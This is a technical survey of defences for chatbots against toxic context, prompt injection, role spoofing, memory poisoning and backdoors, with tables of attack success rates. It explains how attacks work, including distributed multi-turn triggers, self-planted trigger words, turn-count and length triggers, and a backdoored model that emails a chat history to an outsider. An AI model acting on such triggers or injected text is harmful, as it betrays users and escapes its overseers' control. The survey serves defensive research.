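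In one example, the conversation history affected whether DialoGPT's replies were toxic. It gave harmless replies to five questions when each was sent alone. When the same questions came in one conversation, it replied as if they were about sport, called a team a "dumpster fire" in its fourth reply, and insulted people in similar terms in its fifth. Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.16 for the first reply to 0.67 for the last, with scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

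Most toxic replies followed toxic messages. The full attack drew at least one toxic reply in 34% to 67% of conversations with three other chatbots, but only 10% to 12% of conversations included a toxic reply to a non-toxic message. A sanitiser that checks messages one at a time would therefore catch many toxic messages, but it would miss some conversations that turn toxic gradually.

It therefore has to judge the conversation as well as each message. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) pointed out that a remark can be harmless by itself but extremely offensive in context. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), a classifier trained on several turns of hostile conversations did better than one trained on the same data cut to single turns. Training on hostile examples mattered more than including the extra turns.

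Recent detectors also use the whole conversation. *TRACE* (2026) instructs Llama Guard to judge the latest message by what the conversation is building towards. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false alarm rate. This detector looks for people who extract forbidden content a little at a time, so it may do worse on toxicity.

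Flagging a conversation, even correctly, doesn't identify which turn to remove. If the problem doesn't come from a single turn, the software has to rewrite the history, discard it or end the conversation.

### Dropping toxic turns

The simplest way to clean a conversation history is to run a toxicity classifier on each turn and delete the turns it flags before passing the rest to the model. These should include the chatbot's own abusive replies, which the model might otherwise imitate.

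Attacks on undefended chatbots give a rough idea of how much cleaning the history could help a poisoned chatbot. With 30% of threads poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to toxic inputs almost three times as often as to clean ones. If cleaning made every hostile conversation look like a clean one, it would prevent almost two-thirds of the toxic replies to hostile users, but it would not reduce toxic replies to polite users.

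Deleting turns can also remove what the user wants to talk about, such as a threatening message they have received and want help answering. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched user messages for abusive words and found that about a quarter of the apparent insults and threats came from long messages, such as pasted books, fiction and code. After discounting those, it counted insults in only 0.086% of user messages. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would delete about a dozen harmless messages for every insult. Abuse was far more common on BlenderBot 3, so deletion makes more sense for a chatbot like that.

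A hostile user can reword the abuse, as in the attacks on training filters, or repeat it. Weeks and colleagues' classifier caught 65.9% of abusive Wikipedia comments. If a classifier catches abusive turns at that rate and its errors are independent, it misses at least one of two abusive turns 57% of the time. The user can also put the abuse in the newest message, which the software can't delete without leaving the chatbot nothing to answer.

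### Shortening the history

Shortening the history needs no classifier. The software passes on the last few turns, whatever they contain, and drops the rest. If a user opens with abuse but is polite from then on, a chatbot that reads three turns, like those of Weeks and colleagues, no longer receives the abusive message after three more turns.

| The chatbot writes | It reads | Is the abuse still there? |
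|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | Turn 1 | Yes |
| Turn 4 | Turns 1 to 3 | Yes |
| Turn 6 | Turns 3 to 5 | No |

The chatbot no longer sees the abusive message by the third reply, but the message may still influence what it writes. If the message provoked an abusive reply at turn 4, the chatbot still reads that reply when it writes turn 6, and may imitate it. A three-turn window might not have helped DialoGPT in the example above, either. The last three turns before its toxic fifth reply were the user's fourth question, the "dumpster fire" reply and the user's fifth question, so DialoGPT would still have seen the earlier insult.

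A short window also gives the user a larger share of the context. In a conversation that the user starts, the user writes five of the first nine turns (56%) but two of the last three of those (67%). Shortening the window does not weaken an attack by a user who is abusive in every message.

Honest users lose more, because the chatbot no longer has a record of their names, what they were discussing or any sign of distress from a few messages ago. It also has no record of a user's earlier hostility, so it can't become more careful as the conversation goes on.

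### Summarising or rewriting it

A summary can keep the facts of a conversation without the abusive wording. A second language model might replace several turns with "The user insulted the chatbot, then asked about train times." The chatbot still has a record of what happened but no insults to copy. The summary also loses jokes, tone and wording, so the chatbot can no longer answer questions about exactly what someone said.

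The second model also reads the hostile text and may follow instructions hidden in it, as happened with Optimus's replacement replies. PromptArmor, a defence described in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), limits this risk. It asks a language model whether a text contains an attempt to hijack the chatbot and, if so, to quote the offending part. Ordinary software then finds the quoted part in the original and deletes it. An attacker who fools the language model can make the defence miss an attack or delete too much, but can't make the defence add text. The same method could remove abuse with different instructions to the model.

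Summaries can also obscure where a claim came from. If a user falsely says that the chatbot agreed to swear at people, a poor summary may record the agreement as a fact. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks that disguise the origin of stored text, including by getting an AI agent to summarise it. These attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. None succeeded against the paper's defence, which labels each text with its origin when the system first stores it and keeps the label through later changes.

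### Marking who wrote what

The software can also leave the text unchanged and label each part with who wrote it. A user's message can contain text that imitates the chatbot's earlier replies, and a model that treats this text as its own may continue in the same style. Labelling preserves all the context, but it doesn't remove abuse that users write as themselves.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's model should first store the conversation history on its own server, not accept a copy from the user's phone. Wei and colleagues point out that a program that calls a model through an API often sends the history itself and can put anything in the chatbot's earlier turns. On a chat website, the user can submit only a new message.

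The server then has to stop users from typing the labels. Modern chat software marks the speakers with reserved tokens and converts anything similar that a user types into ordinary text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) goes further and deletes the text of reserved markers from untrusted input. It repeats this until no markers are left, because deleting one can join the pieces of another.

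Removing exact markers isn't enough, because models also recognise speakers in other ways. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who wrote a text from how it sounds, even when it is labelled as someone else's. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that models rely on a mixture of style and formatting. They put imitation user messages into the output of tools, such as a program that fetches emails. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and most of the other models they tested acted on these messages over 95% of the time.

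The correct rule is simply to find the most recent reserved marker and read the label after it. Edelman and colleagues think models don't learn it because style and formatting give the right answer in almost all ordinary training data. Training on forgeries helps mainly with the kind it covers. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to resist imitation markers, it remained just as vulnerable to misleading style. Training it to resist misleading style helped slightly against a few imitation markers, but not against imitations of Qwen's own markers.

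Edelman and colleagues had more success with detection. The software always has a record of who wrote each message, so detection only requires finding out which speaker the model attributes the text to. Asking the model is unreliable, because the forged text can include instructions about how to answer. They instead trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the perceived speaker from the model's internal activations. The probe separated forged from clean text almost perfectly, although its training conversations consisted of random tokens.

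A chatbot developer could use such a probe to find parts of a user's message that the model mistakes for its own words, and delete them. Edelman and colleagues tested only tool outputs, but Ye and colleagues also forged text in users' messages. They used a similar probe to measure the degree of confusion, which predicted whether an attack would work.

### Training models to keep speakers apart

StruQ divides the input into a prompt and data, and also trains the model to obey the prompt and only process the data. More than half of the training examples are unchanged. The rest have an extra instruction in the data, sometimes after a forged reply, and the model learns to answer only the real prompt.

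On a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, this defence cut the success rate of the strongest forged-reply attack from 96% to 0%. An adaptive attack that used another language model to refine its wording succeeded against the defence 9% of the time, and one that used the model's weights to search for an effective string succeeded 58% of the time. The defence hardly affected the quality of normal answers.

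*SecAlign* (2024) replaced ordinary fine-tuning with DPO to train the model to prefer answering the real instruction over obeying the injected one. In early tests, the string-search attack never succeeded. When *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) repeated the attack on more varied tasks, it succeeded up to 72% of the time against SecAlign and over 80% against StruQ.

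The next version, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), varied the position of the injected text and used the model's own answers as training targets, to avoid changing its normal behaviour. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecPO* that it had two remaining weaknesses. It trained only on simple attacks, and DPO kept the model too close to the undefended original. Their loss is:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(h\mid x')}{M_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(a\mid x')}{M_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right)$$

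Here $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the same input with an injected instruction, $h$ is the answer to the real instruction and $a$ is the answer that obeys the attacker. Ordinary DPO would use $x'$ for both the new model $M_\theta$ and the undefended model $M_{\text{ref}}$. $M_{\text{ref}}$ usually prefers $a$ when it reads $x'$, so the DPO loss falls even if $M_\theta$ is only indifferent between the two answers. SecPO instead compares $M_\theta$ with $M_{\text{ref}}$ on clean input, where $h$ is the obvious choice, so indifference still gives a high loss.

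SecPO also trains on much stronger attacks, found by trying 240 variations for each example. The table shows attack success rates (%) on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Evolutionary search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Tree search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 90.1 | 12.5 |
| Attacker trained on the defended model, 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |

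Meta-SecAlign did almost as well as SecPO until the attacker adapted. SecPO is an improvement, and scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, but one task in eight still failed against a persistent attacker.

These results mostly concern hijacked instructions, not toxicity. SecPO assumes the user is honest and the attacker has planted text in a document or website, and it explicitly excludes malicious users. A chatbot can't ignore everything its user writes as mere data, because it has to respond to the user. The method may be more useful for text a user pastes in, or for other people's posts in an open forum.

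Protection can also lapse once text becomes part of the history. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model with injected instructions designed to activate after a later message. None took effect when they arrived, but 11.8% did one turn later, after a harmless message from the user. A sanitiser therefore needs to treat untrusted text as untrusted for as long as it stays in the conversation.

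### Cleaning long-term memory

A chatbot with long-term memory can retrieve text that is no longer in its context window. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has only an ordinary account and sends only queries. The attacker targeted an AI agent that looks up hospital records and uses one memory for all staff, trying to make it store a false note that would lead it to return the wrong patient's records to another user.

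With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With six genuine entries already stored, it succeeded less than 7% of the time, because the agent mostly retrieved those instead. Retrieving ten entries instead of three raised the success rate to 38%. Retrieving fewer entries limits the damage but makes the memory less useful, just as reading less of the conversation limits damage but makes the conversation history less useful.

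Sunil and colleagues' sanitiser gave each new entry a trust score and stored only those that scored highly. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, it rejected all 23 candidates, good or bad. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score. The scoring could even check answers against the correct ones in the dataset, which a live service couldn't do.

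Keeping users' memories separate looks more reliable than cleaning a shared one. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls this type of attack impractical because the attacker needs access to the victim's own agent. That objection applies to a chatbot that remembers each user separately, but not to the hospital system, where everybody shares a memory. The experiments measured incorrect records, so they don't show how well a sanitiser would keep abuse out of memory.

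### Grok's extremist posts

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to software "upstream" of the chatbot and independent of its language model. The company said old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours. If this is right, the posts influenced Grok through its context, without retraining.

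Grok's instructions also played a part. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI also said that an unintended change had given Grok further instructions, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes one that told it not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". It is hard to tell from outside how much the posts and the instructions each contributed.

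xAI said that it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse. Removing extremist posts from the context would have given Grok less to echo, but it would have left the instruction to offend people in place. Putting other people's posts in a separate data channel, as StruQ does with untrusted text, might stop them from giving a forum chatbot orders. It wouldn't necessarily stop the chatbot from picking up their tone.

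## Triggers in the conversation, and defences while the reply is produced

Deleting abuse from the conversation history doesn't remove a backdoor's trigger, which is usually harmless text. If the model already has a backdoor and the developer doesn't know the trigger, the software can still try to remove the trigger before the model reads it, or steer the model away from the planted reply as it writes.

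The attackers in this section all had more control over training than an attacker who controls only one side of the conversation. Some wrote the replies the model learned from, and others ran the training or tampered with its code. Their success rates therefore don't measure how well someone could plant a backdoor by posing as a user. Planting one that way took hundreds of poisoned conversations, even on very small chatbots. But a user alone can often activate a backdoor that somebody else planted, sometimes by accident.

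### Deleting words that don't fit

Many triggers are odd words dropped into normal sentences. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a defence that looks for them. A small language model, GPT-2, first calculates the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole message, which is high when the text is hard to predict. The software then leaves out each word in turn and calculates the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of word $i$ is:

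$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the model. Suppose the message "My train leaves purple at nine" has a perplexity of 900. Removing "purple" lowers the perplexity to 80, so that word scores 820. Removing "train" lowers it only to 850, so that word scores 50. With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes "purple" and keeps "train".

Qi and colleagues tested on clean text and chose the lowest threshold that didn't hurt accuracy. A defender without suitable clean text can set the threshold to zero, as *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) did. That deletes every word whose removal makes the message even slightly more predictable.

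Qi and colleagues tested ONION on text classifiers, assuming the attacker had already planted a backdoor. ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one attack on film reviews, the backdoor always worked when ONION left the trigger in place, and 18% of the time when ONION deleted it.

It also deleted about 0.6 normal words per clean review, most of them rare. A film review is still recognisably positive without one rare word, but in a chatbot conversation that word may be a surname or a medicine that the user is asking about.

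ONION is much weaker when the trigger is a whole natural sentence, since no single word stands out. In the ONION paper's own tests, it reduced the success of an attack with a sentence trigger by only 22 to 63 percentage points. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) set ONION to reject about 1% of clean texts and found that it let through 94% to 100% of texts with a sentence trigger. They also found that it was worse at protecting classifiers of offensive language, even against single-word triggers. Swear words are rare too, so ONION deleted them along with the trigger, and the classifier then judged the offensive text harmless. In a chatbot this mistake might be useful, because it would remove some of the abuse that provokes toxic replies.

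Results on large language models depend heavily on the attack. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), attacks still succeeded between 1.60% and 100% of the time when ONION was used as the defence.

### Rewriting the message or disturbing it

In back-translation, the software translates the user's message into another language and back, then gives the model the result. This should preserve the meaning but may remove an odd word or an unusual sentence structure, so it can remove a trigger without having to find it.

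*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) tested back-translation with Chinese as the intermediate language. The success rates of three older attacks fell from 82–100% to 50–79%. As with rewriting the training data, a trigger that is an ordinary sentence or a topic can survive, while slang and exact wording may be lost.

RAP, Yang and colleagues' own defence, relies on how the output changes when the defender disturbs the input. They designed it for classifiers and assumed that the attacker had trained the classifier and handed it over. It works in four steps.

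1. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "inoffensive", which an attacker might want the classifier to give to abusive text.
2. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word inside the model. The aim is that adding the word to clean inoffensive text noticeably lowers the probability of the protected label.
3. When a new text $x$ receives the protected label, the software adds the rare word $\hat t$ and runs the classifier again.
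4. If the probability hardly falls, the software rejects the text as poisoned.

With $y$ as the protected label, the fall in probability is:

$$\delta(x)=P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x+\hat t)$$

The method works because a trigger normally overrides everything else in the text. Yang and colleagues found that a trigger still worked almost every time when they surrounded it with random words, so adding one more word makes little difference. The label of a clean text depends on all its words, so an added word tends to affect it more.

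On two collections of offensive language, RAP let through under 0.2% of triggered texts in five of six tests and 9.67% in the sixth, again while rejecting about 1% of clean texts. It needs only two runs of the model, whereas ONION needs a perplexity calculation for every word. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about RAP could train the model to be as steady on clean text as on triggered text, removing the difference RAP measures.

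A chatbot outputs a whole reply, so it has no fixed label to protect. To use "toxic reply" as the label and check whether the reply stays toxic after the disturbance, a developer would need to recognise toxic replies, and could then simply block them.

### Triggers spread over several turns

An attacker can split a trigger into parts and put them in different messages, so that the backdoor activates only when all the parts are in the conversation. Two papers from 2024 demonstrated such backdoors in chatbots.

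In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) split the trigger across two topics. The attacker trains a chatbot and releases it for others to use. The chatbot refuses a harmful question on either topic alone, but answers it if the other topic has already come up. In a second version, the topic that comes up first is harmless.

When both topics were harmful, the attack succeeded in 94% of tests on the chatbot Vicuna-7B, while a model trained without the poison gave harmful answers in 12%. When the first topic was innocent, the rates were 93% and 3%. The backdoored model still refused 96% of harmful questions when only one of the topics had appeared, so a safety test made of single questions would probably miss the backdoor.

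Hao and colleagues tested only further safety training, which tries to repair the weights, and it left attack success rates above 70% on Vicuna-7B. They didn't test any defence that works on the conversation. ONION would probably do little here, since every message is a natural question with no odd word in it. Back-translation probably wouldn't help either, since it should preserve the topics.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, split the trigger into two short pieces of text, one in each of two user messages. The pieces were rare words, people's names, or strings found by computer search. Their attacker writes whole dialogues for the training data. The planted behaviour was a fixed refusal to help, not abuse, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxicity. The training data also included dialogues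 with only one piece and a normal reply, which taught the model to refuse only when both pieces had appeared.

The backdoor usually worked even when the two parts of the trigger came in the opposite order. It also often worked, though less reliably, when an extra exchange separated them. A defender therefore can't assume that the parts will appear in the same positions as in the training data.

### Counting the combinations

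To find a split trigger by trial and error, a defender has to remove or test several pieces of text together. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the conversation. If the user has sent $T$ messages of $n$ words each, and the trigger is $k$ words in $k$ different messages, the number of possible triggers is:

$$\binom{T}{k}n^k$$

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the messages, and the second is the number of ways to choose one word from each. A defender who doesn't know $k$ has to consider every possible value. This table assumes 20 words per message.

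| User messages | Single words | Pairs in different messages | Any number of parts, at most one per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| 5 | 100 | 4,000 | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 200 | 18,000 | 17 trillion |

The work of searching for a trigger grows as a power of the number of messages if the trigger's number of parts is known, and exponentially if it isn't. The attacker doesn't face a similar increase in work, because the model learns the combination from examples.

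This count applies to a defender who tests combinations. ONION instead checks how odd each word is, so its running time grows only with the number of words. Tong and colleagues' own estimate is proportional to the number of words, although they write that the running time grows exponentially with length. Cleaning their training data would still have taken about 80 hours, so they cleaned only the test conversations.

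The table shows their attack success rates in per cent when 5% of the training dialogues are poisoned. BKI, an older defence, looks for single words that strongly affect the model's internal activations. The last column shows decayed contrastive decoding, Tong and colleagues' own defence.

| Model and trigger | No defence | ONION | BKI | Decayed contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare words | 99.05 | 1.73 | 98.96 | 14.37 |
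| Mistral-7B, names | 97.58 | 54.55 | 98.61 | 12.47 |
| Mistral-7B, searched strings | 93.94 | 11.77 | 93.85 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, rare words | 74.98 | 70.82 | 74.55 | 17.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 62.86 | 54.55 | 62.94 | 5.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, searched strings | 64.76 | 31.08 | 63.55 | 13.16 |

BKI failed completely. One part of the trigger has little effect alone, so BKI has no reason to pick it out.

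Splitting the trigger helps ONION in one respect, because deleting either part is enough to keep the backdoor from activating. If ONION deletes each part with probability $d$ and its errors are independent, both parts survive with probability $(1-d)^2$. ONION roughly halved the success of the name trigger on Mistral, which would have required deleting each name only about a quarter of the time. An attacker who wanted to resist deletion would do better to repeat one trigger several times than to split it.

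The simpler explanation for ONION's poor result on Llama-3 with rare words is that the model hadn't learned the combination properly. It gave the planted refusal in about 38% of conversations with only one part of the trigger and in 36% of those with neither, so deleting trigger words couldn't help much.

### Correcting the first words of the reply

Decayed contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses each token of its reply, without altering the conversation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next token from the last one, but the software can also compute a prediction from an earlier layer. Tong and colleagues compare the last layer's prediction with an intermediate layer's, and favour tokens to which the intermediate layer assigned lower probabilities.

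They choose the intermediate layer afresh for each token, from among the last eight, by taking the one whose prediction differs most from the final one. If $q_{\text{final}}$ and $q_{\text{mid}}$ are the two predictions, the score of a candidate token $x$ is:

$$\text{score}_t(x)=\log q_{\text{final}}(x)-e^{-t}\log q_{\text{mid}}(x)$$

Here $t$ is the position in the reply, starting from 0. (In the paper's formula, the decay applies equally to every candidate and would cancel out, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.) The method also excludes tokens whose probability at the last layer is too low.

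Suppose the intermediate layer gives a probability of 30% to a word that opens the planted refusal and 5% to a word that opens a helpful answer. The last layer gives them 50% and 35%, so the model would normally refuse. At full strength, the contrast divides each word's last-layer probability by its intermediate-layer probability. The refusal word gets 0.50/0.30, or about 1.7, and the helpful word gets 0.35/0.05, or 7, so the helpful word scores higher.

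The contrast has to fade because the later layers also contribute knowledge and style, and subtracting an earlier prediction removes some of both. In early tests without the decay, normal replies got worse. The weight $e^{-t}$ is 1 for the first token, 0.37 for the second and 0.14 for the third. With the same probabilities as in the example, the helpful word would still score higher than the refusal at the second token, but lower at the third. By then the model has usually begun a normal answer and tends to continue it.

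The method needs no second model and no extra runs, since the model computes the intermediate layers anyway. It needs access to those layers, so developers who use a model through an API usually can't apply it. It also causes some loss of quality. Tong and colleagues call the loss slight, but the figure in their text, less than one point out of ten, compares two different models, so it doesn't measure it.

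The fall to 0.35% is the best case and occurred on Mistral with searched strings, where ONION also did well. Over all 18 combinations of model, trigger and injection rate, decayed contrastive decoding left attack success rates between 0.35% and 31.52%. It beat ONION in 12 combinations, including all those with names as triggers. ONION did better in the other six, five of which were on Mistral.

A fixed refusal is also easy for this defence to counter, because it always begins with the same few words and the contrast is strongest there. An abusive reply can begin in many ways. An attacker who knew about the defence could train the model to open politely and turn abusive a sentence later, when the contrast has almost disappeared. The attacker might also try to make the backdoor appear only in the last layer, so that subtracting an earlier prediction would strengthen it. Tong and colleagues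 did not test either attack.

### Triggers in the chatbot's own replies

All the input defences above clean what the user writes. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is an uncommon but ordinary word in one of the model's own earlier replies. The user first asks a harmless question that is likely to make the model use that word in its answer. When the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies.

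The attacker in this study is two-sided, since the poisoned dialogues include both the earlier reply with the trigger word and the harmful answer that follows. At a 5% injection rate, 50 of the 1,000 training dialogues were poisoned this way, and another 50 taught the model to refuse the same requests when the trigger word was absent. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Model | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | RAP |
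|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 93.75 | 84.21 | 75.81 | 92.19 |
| Mistral | 100.00 | 100.00 | 97.44 | 83.33 |
| Gemma | 100.00 | 100.00 | 96.15 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.78 | 90.32 | 70.97 | 81.58 |

None of the defences came close to stopping the attack. Each figure for LLaMA-2 is based on only about 60 conversations, and most of the others on fewer, so the smaller differences could be chance. These include the fall from 93.75% to 84.21% (48 out of 57) with ONION and the apparent rise on DeepSeek-R1. The larger fall with back-translation on LLaMA-2 is probably real.

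Back-translation may well have achieved that by changing the wording of the harmful request, which the model then refused more often. It can't have done so by removing the trigger, because Zhang and colleagues counted only conversations in which the word appeared in the model's first reply.

The success rates therefore leave out conversations in which the user failed to elicit the word. LLaMA-2 produced it in 60% of the undefended tests. An attacker can largely avoid such failures by choosing the questions. With five hand-picked questions, every model used the word every time.

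RAP's result is particularly hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say the method measures the probability of a target label, as in the original, but don't explain what that label is for a chatbot that writes free text.

They also left the most obvious defences untested. One is to clean the chatbot's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. The software could back-translate or summarise both, which might replace the trigger word with a synonym. It could also drop the chatbot's earlier replies altogether, but the chatbot would then have no record of what it had said. Deleting toxic turns wouldn't help, because the reply that contains the trigger is harmless, and ONION would probably keep a trigger word that fits its sentence.

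The other defence is an output filter. It would let the first reply through, but the second openly answers a harmful request. A guard model could classify that reply like any other, and might flag the request too. It could also catch a version of the backdoor that produced insults.

Such a version would also affect honest users. Zhang and colleagues chose their trigger word partly because it is rare, but it appears in about one exchange in 500 in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that would be roughly 2,000. In the backdoor they built, an accidental trigger does nothing unless the user then asks for something harmful. If the planted behaviour were abuse, ordinary conversations would set it off every day.

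### Triggers that aren't words at all

A backdoor can also depend on how far a conversation has gone. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one that makes the chatbot give a fixed response from its ninth reply onwards. The attacker tampers with the code that calculates the training loss and leaves the stored training data unchanged, so filtering that data could not detect the attack.

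Averaged over four models, the backdoor worked in 98.10% of the replies it was meant to affect, and it almost never worked before the ninth reply. It still worked 94.83% to 99.82% of the time against the defences ONION and back-translation, since neither changes the number of turns. One model behaved normally at the eighth reply even when the conversation was very long, so total length wasn't the trigger.

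Lu and colleagues also tried to hide the number of turns. Replacing the labels that mark each speaker did little, because the model could still infer its place in the conversation from the rest of the format. Rewriting the whole conversation in an unfamiliar format cut the attack's success rate to below 5%, but models with and without a backdoor then lost nearly half of their score on a test of general knowledge.

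*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. The attacker supplies poisoned training examples, including the outputs to learn, but doesn't control the training. As few as 90 of these examples gave an average success rate of 91.43%, measured mostly on classification tasks. A user working with the attacker can deliberately write an input of the right length, or an ordinary user can reach that length just by continuing to talk. In a proof of concept for the second case, a long conversation led the model to issue a command that would email the chat history to an outsider.

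Honest users' long conversations can weaken a length trigger, but not a word trigger, because they are counterexamples in the training data. Adding 100 correctly labelled examples of the trigger length lowered the attack's success rate to 78.12% when the trigger was one exact length, but the rate was still 94.90% when the trigger was any length above a minimum. A busy chatbot would have far more than 100 long conversations to train on, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough to stop the attack.

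Shortening the conversation history looks like the most promising defence against both kinds of trigger, although neither study tried it. A chatbot that reads only the last three turns never has nine replies in its context, and its input stays short unless somebody writes a very long message. An attacker who knew the size of the window could set the trigger to an earlier turn or a shorter length, but the backdoor would then be easier to find because it would show up in short test conversations.

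## Finding and removing a backdoor from a trained chatbot

Decoding defences leave the backdoor in the model's weights, so they have to work on every triggered reply for as long as the chatbot runs. A developer with access to the weights can instead look for the trigger before release, or try to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Some recent methods do this well in tests, but nobody has tested any of them on a chatbot that an attacker backdoored by talking to it.

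Researchers designed most of these methods for people who download somebody else's model and have little besides its weights. The developer of a chatbot that learns from its users is in a better position because it also has the previous version of the model, the conversations, and control over training.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner from Microsoft that tries to extract a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples unusually well and that triggers have recognisable effects inside the model.

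1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes out a training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text.
2. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model.
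4. It puts each of the top ten candidates in front of 24 unrelated questions. If one of them makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The ranking in the third step uses this score, where $x$ is the candidate and $P$ is the set of prompts:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,A(x,p)+\delta\,H(x,p)+\zeta\,D(x,p)\Big]$$

A real trigger should make all three terms low. $A$ is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the prompt. It is low for triggers because backdoored models process them almost separately from the rest of the text. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the reply, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. $D$ is based on the log-probability of the reply the model gave without the candidate, which falls when the candidate changes the model's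 behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced one fixed hateful sentence. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five, two because the second step didn't pick out the trigger and three because the third step selected pieces of the hateful sentence instead.

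The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Would the scanner find a toxicity backdoor?

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, so their output varied with the task, but the scanner still found a working trigger in five of them. The paper calls its results on varied responses promising but preliminary.

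Varied abuse would weaken the entropy term, because an insult that responds to the conversation can be as unpredictable as a polite answer. For the code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues cut the weight of entropy from 0.6 to 0.2 and relied more on attention. The abusive replies also wouldn't be nearly identical, so the final step would need a new test. The developer can easily measure RTR with and without each candidate instead.

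The first step is more doubtful. Half of the examples in the scanner's test datasets were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the prompt. Abuse made up a much smaller share of the data in Weeks and colleagues' backdoor attack, so the chatbot may memorise much less of it. *ToxScreen* also notes that the scanner assumes every poisoned prompt starts with a fixed phrase and doesn't extend to triggers whose position varies.

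A chatbot that learns to copy its users may start using a backdoor's trigger in its own replies. Dialogue-based learning trains only on replies, but for this kind of chatbot, the attacker's harmless messages containing the trigger are training targets too. To find the trigger, a developer could sample a large number of replies and look for phrases that the previous version hardly ever used. This wouldn't work on an assistant that never trains on users' messages as replies.

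A developer who still has the new training conversations may be able to skip the first two steps and run only the last two on phrases that recur in them. If this reveals a trigger, the developer could search for every conversation that contains it, delete the poisoned ones and retrain from the previous version. These adaptations are plausible but untested.

### Trying every word

*ToxScreen* tested a simpler search on its collection of about 800 backdoored models. The defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The search inserts about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

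This test favored the defender because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and put every candidate in the position the trigger had in training. A real developer might not have the right phrase on the list. Trying all pairs of 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million phrases.

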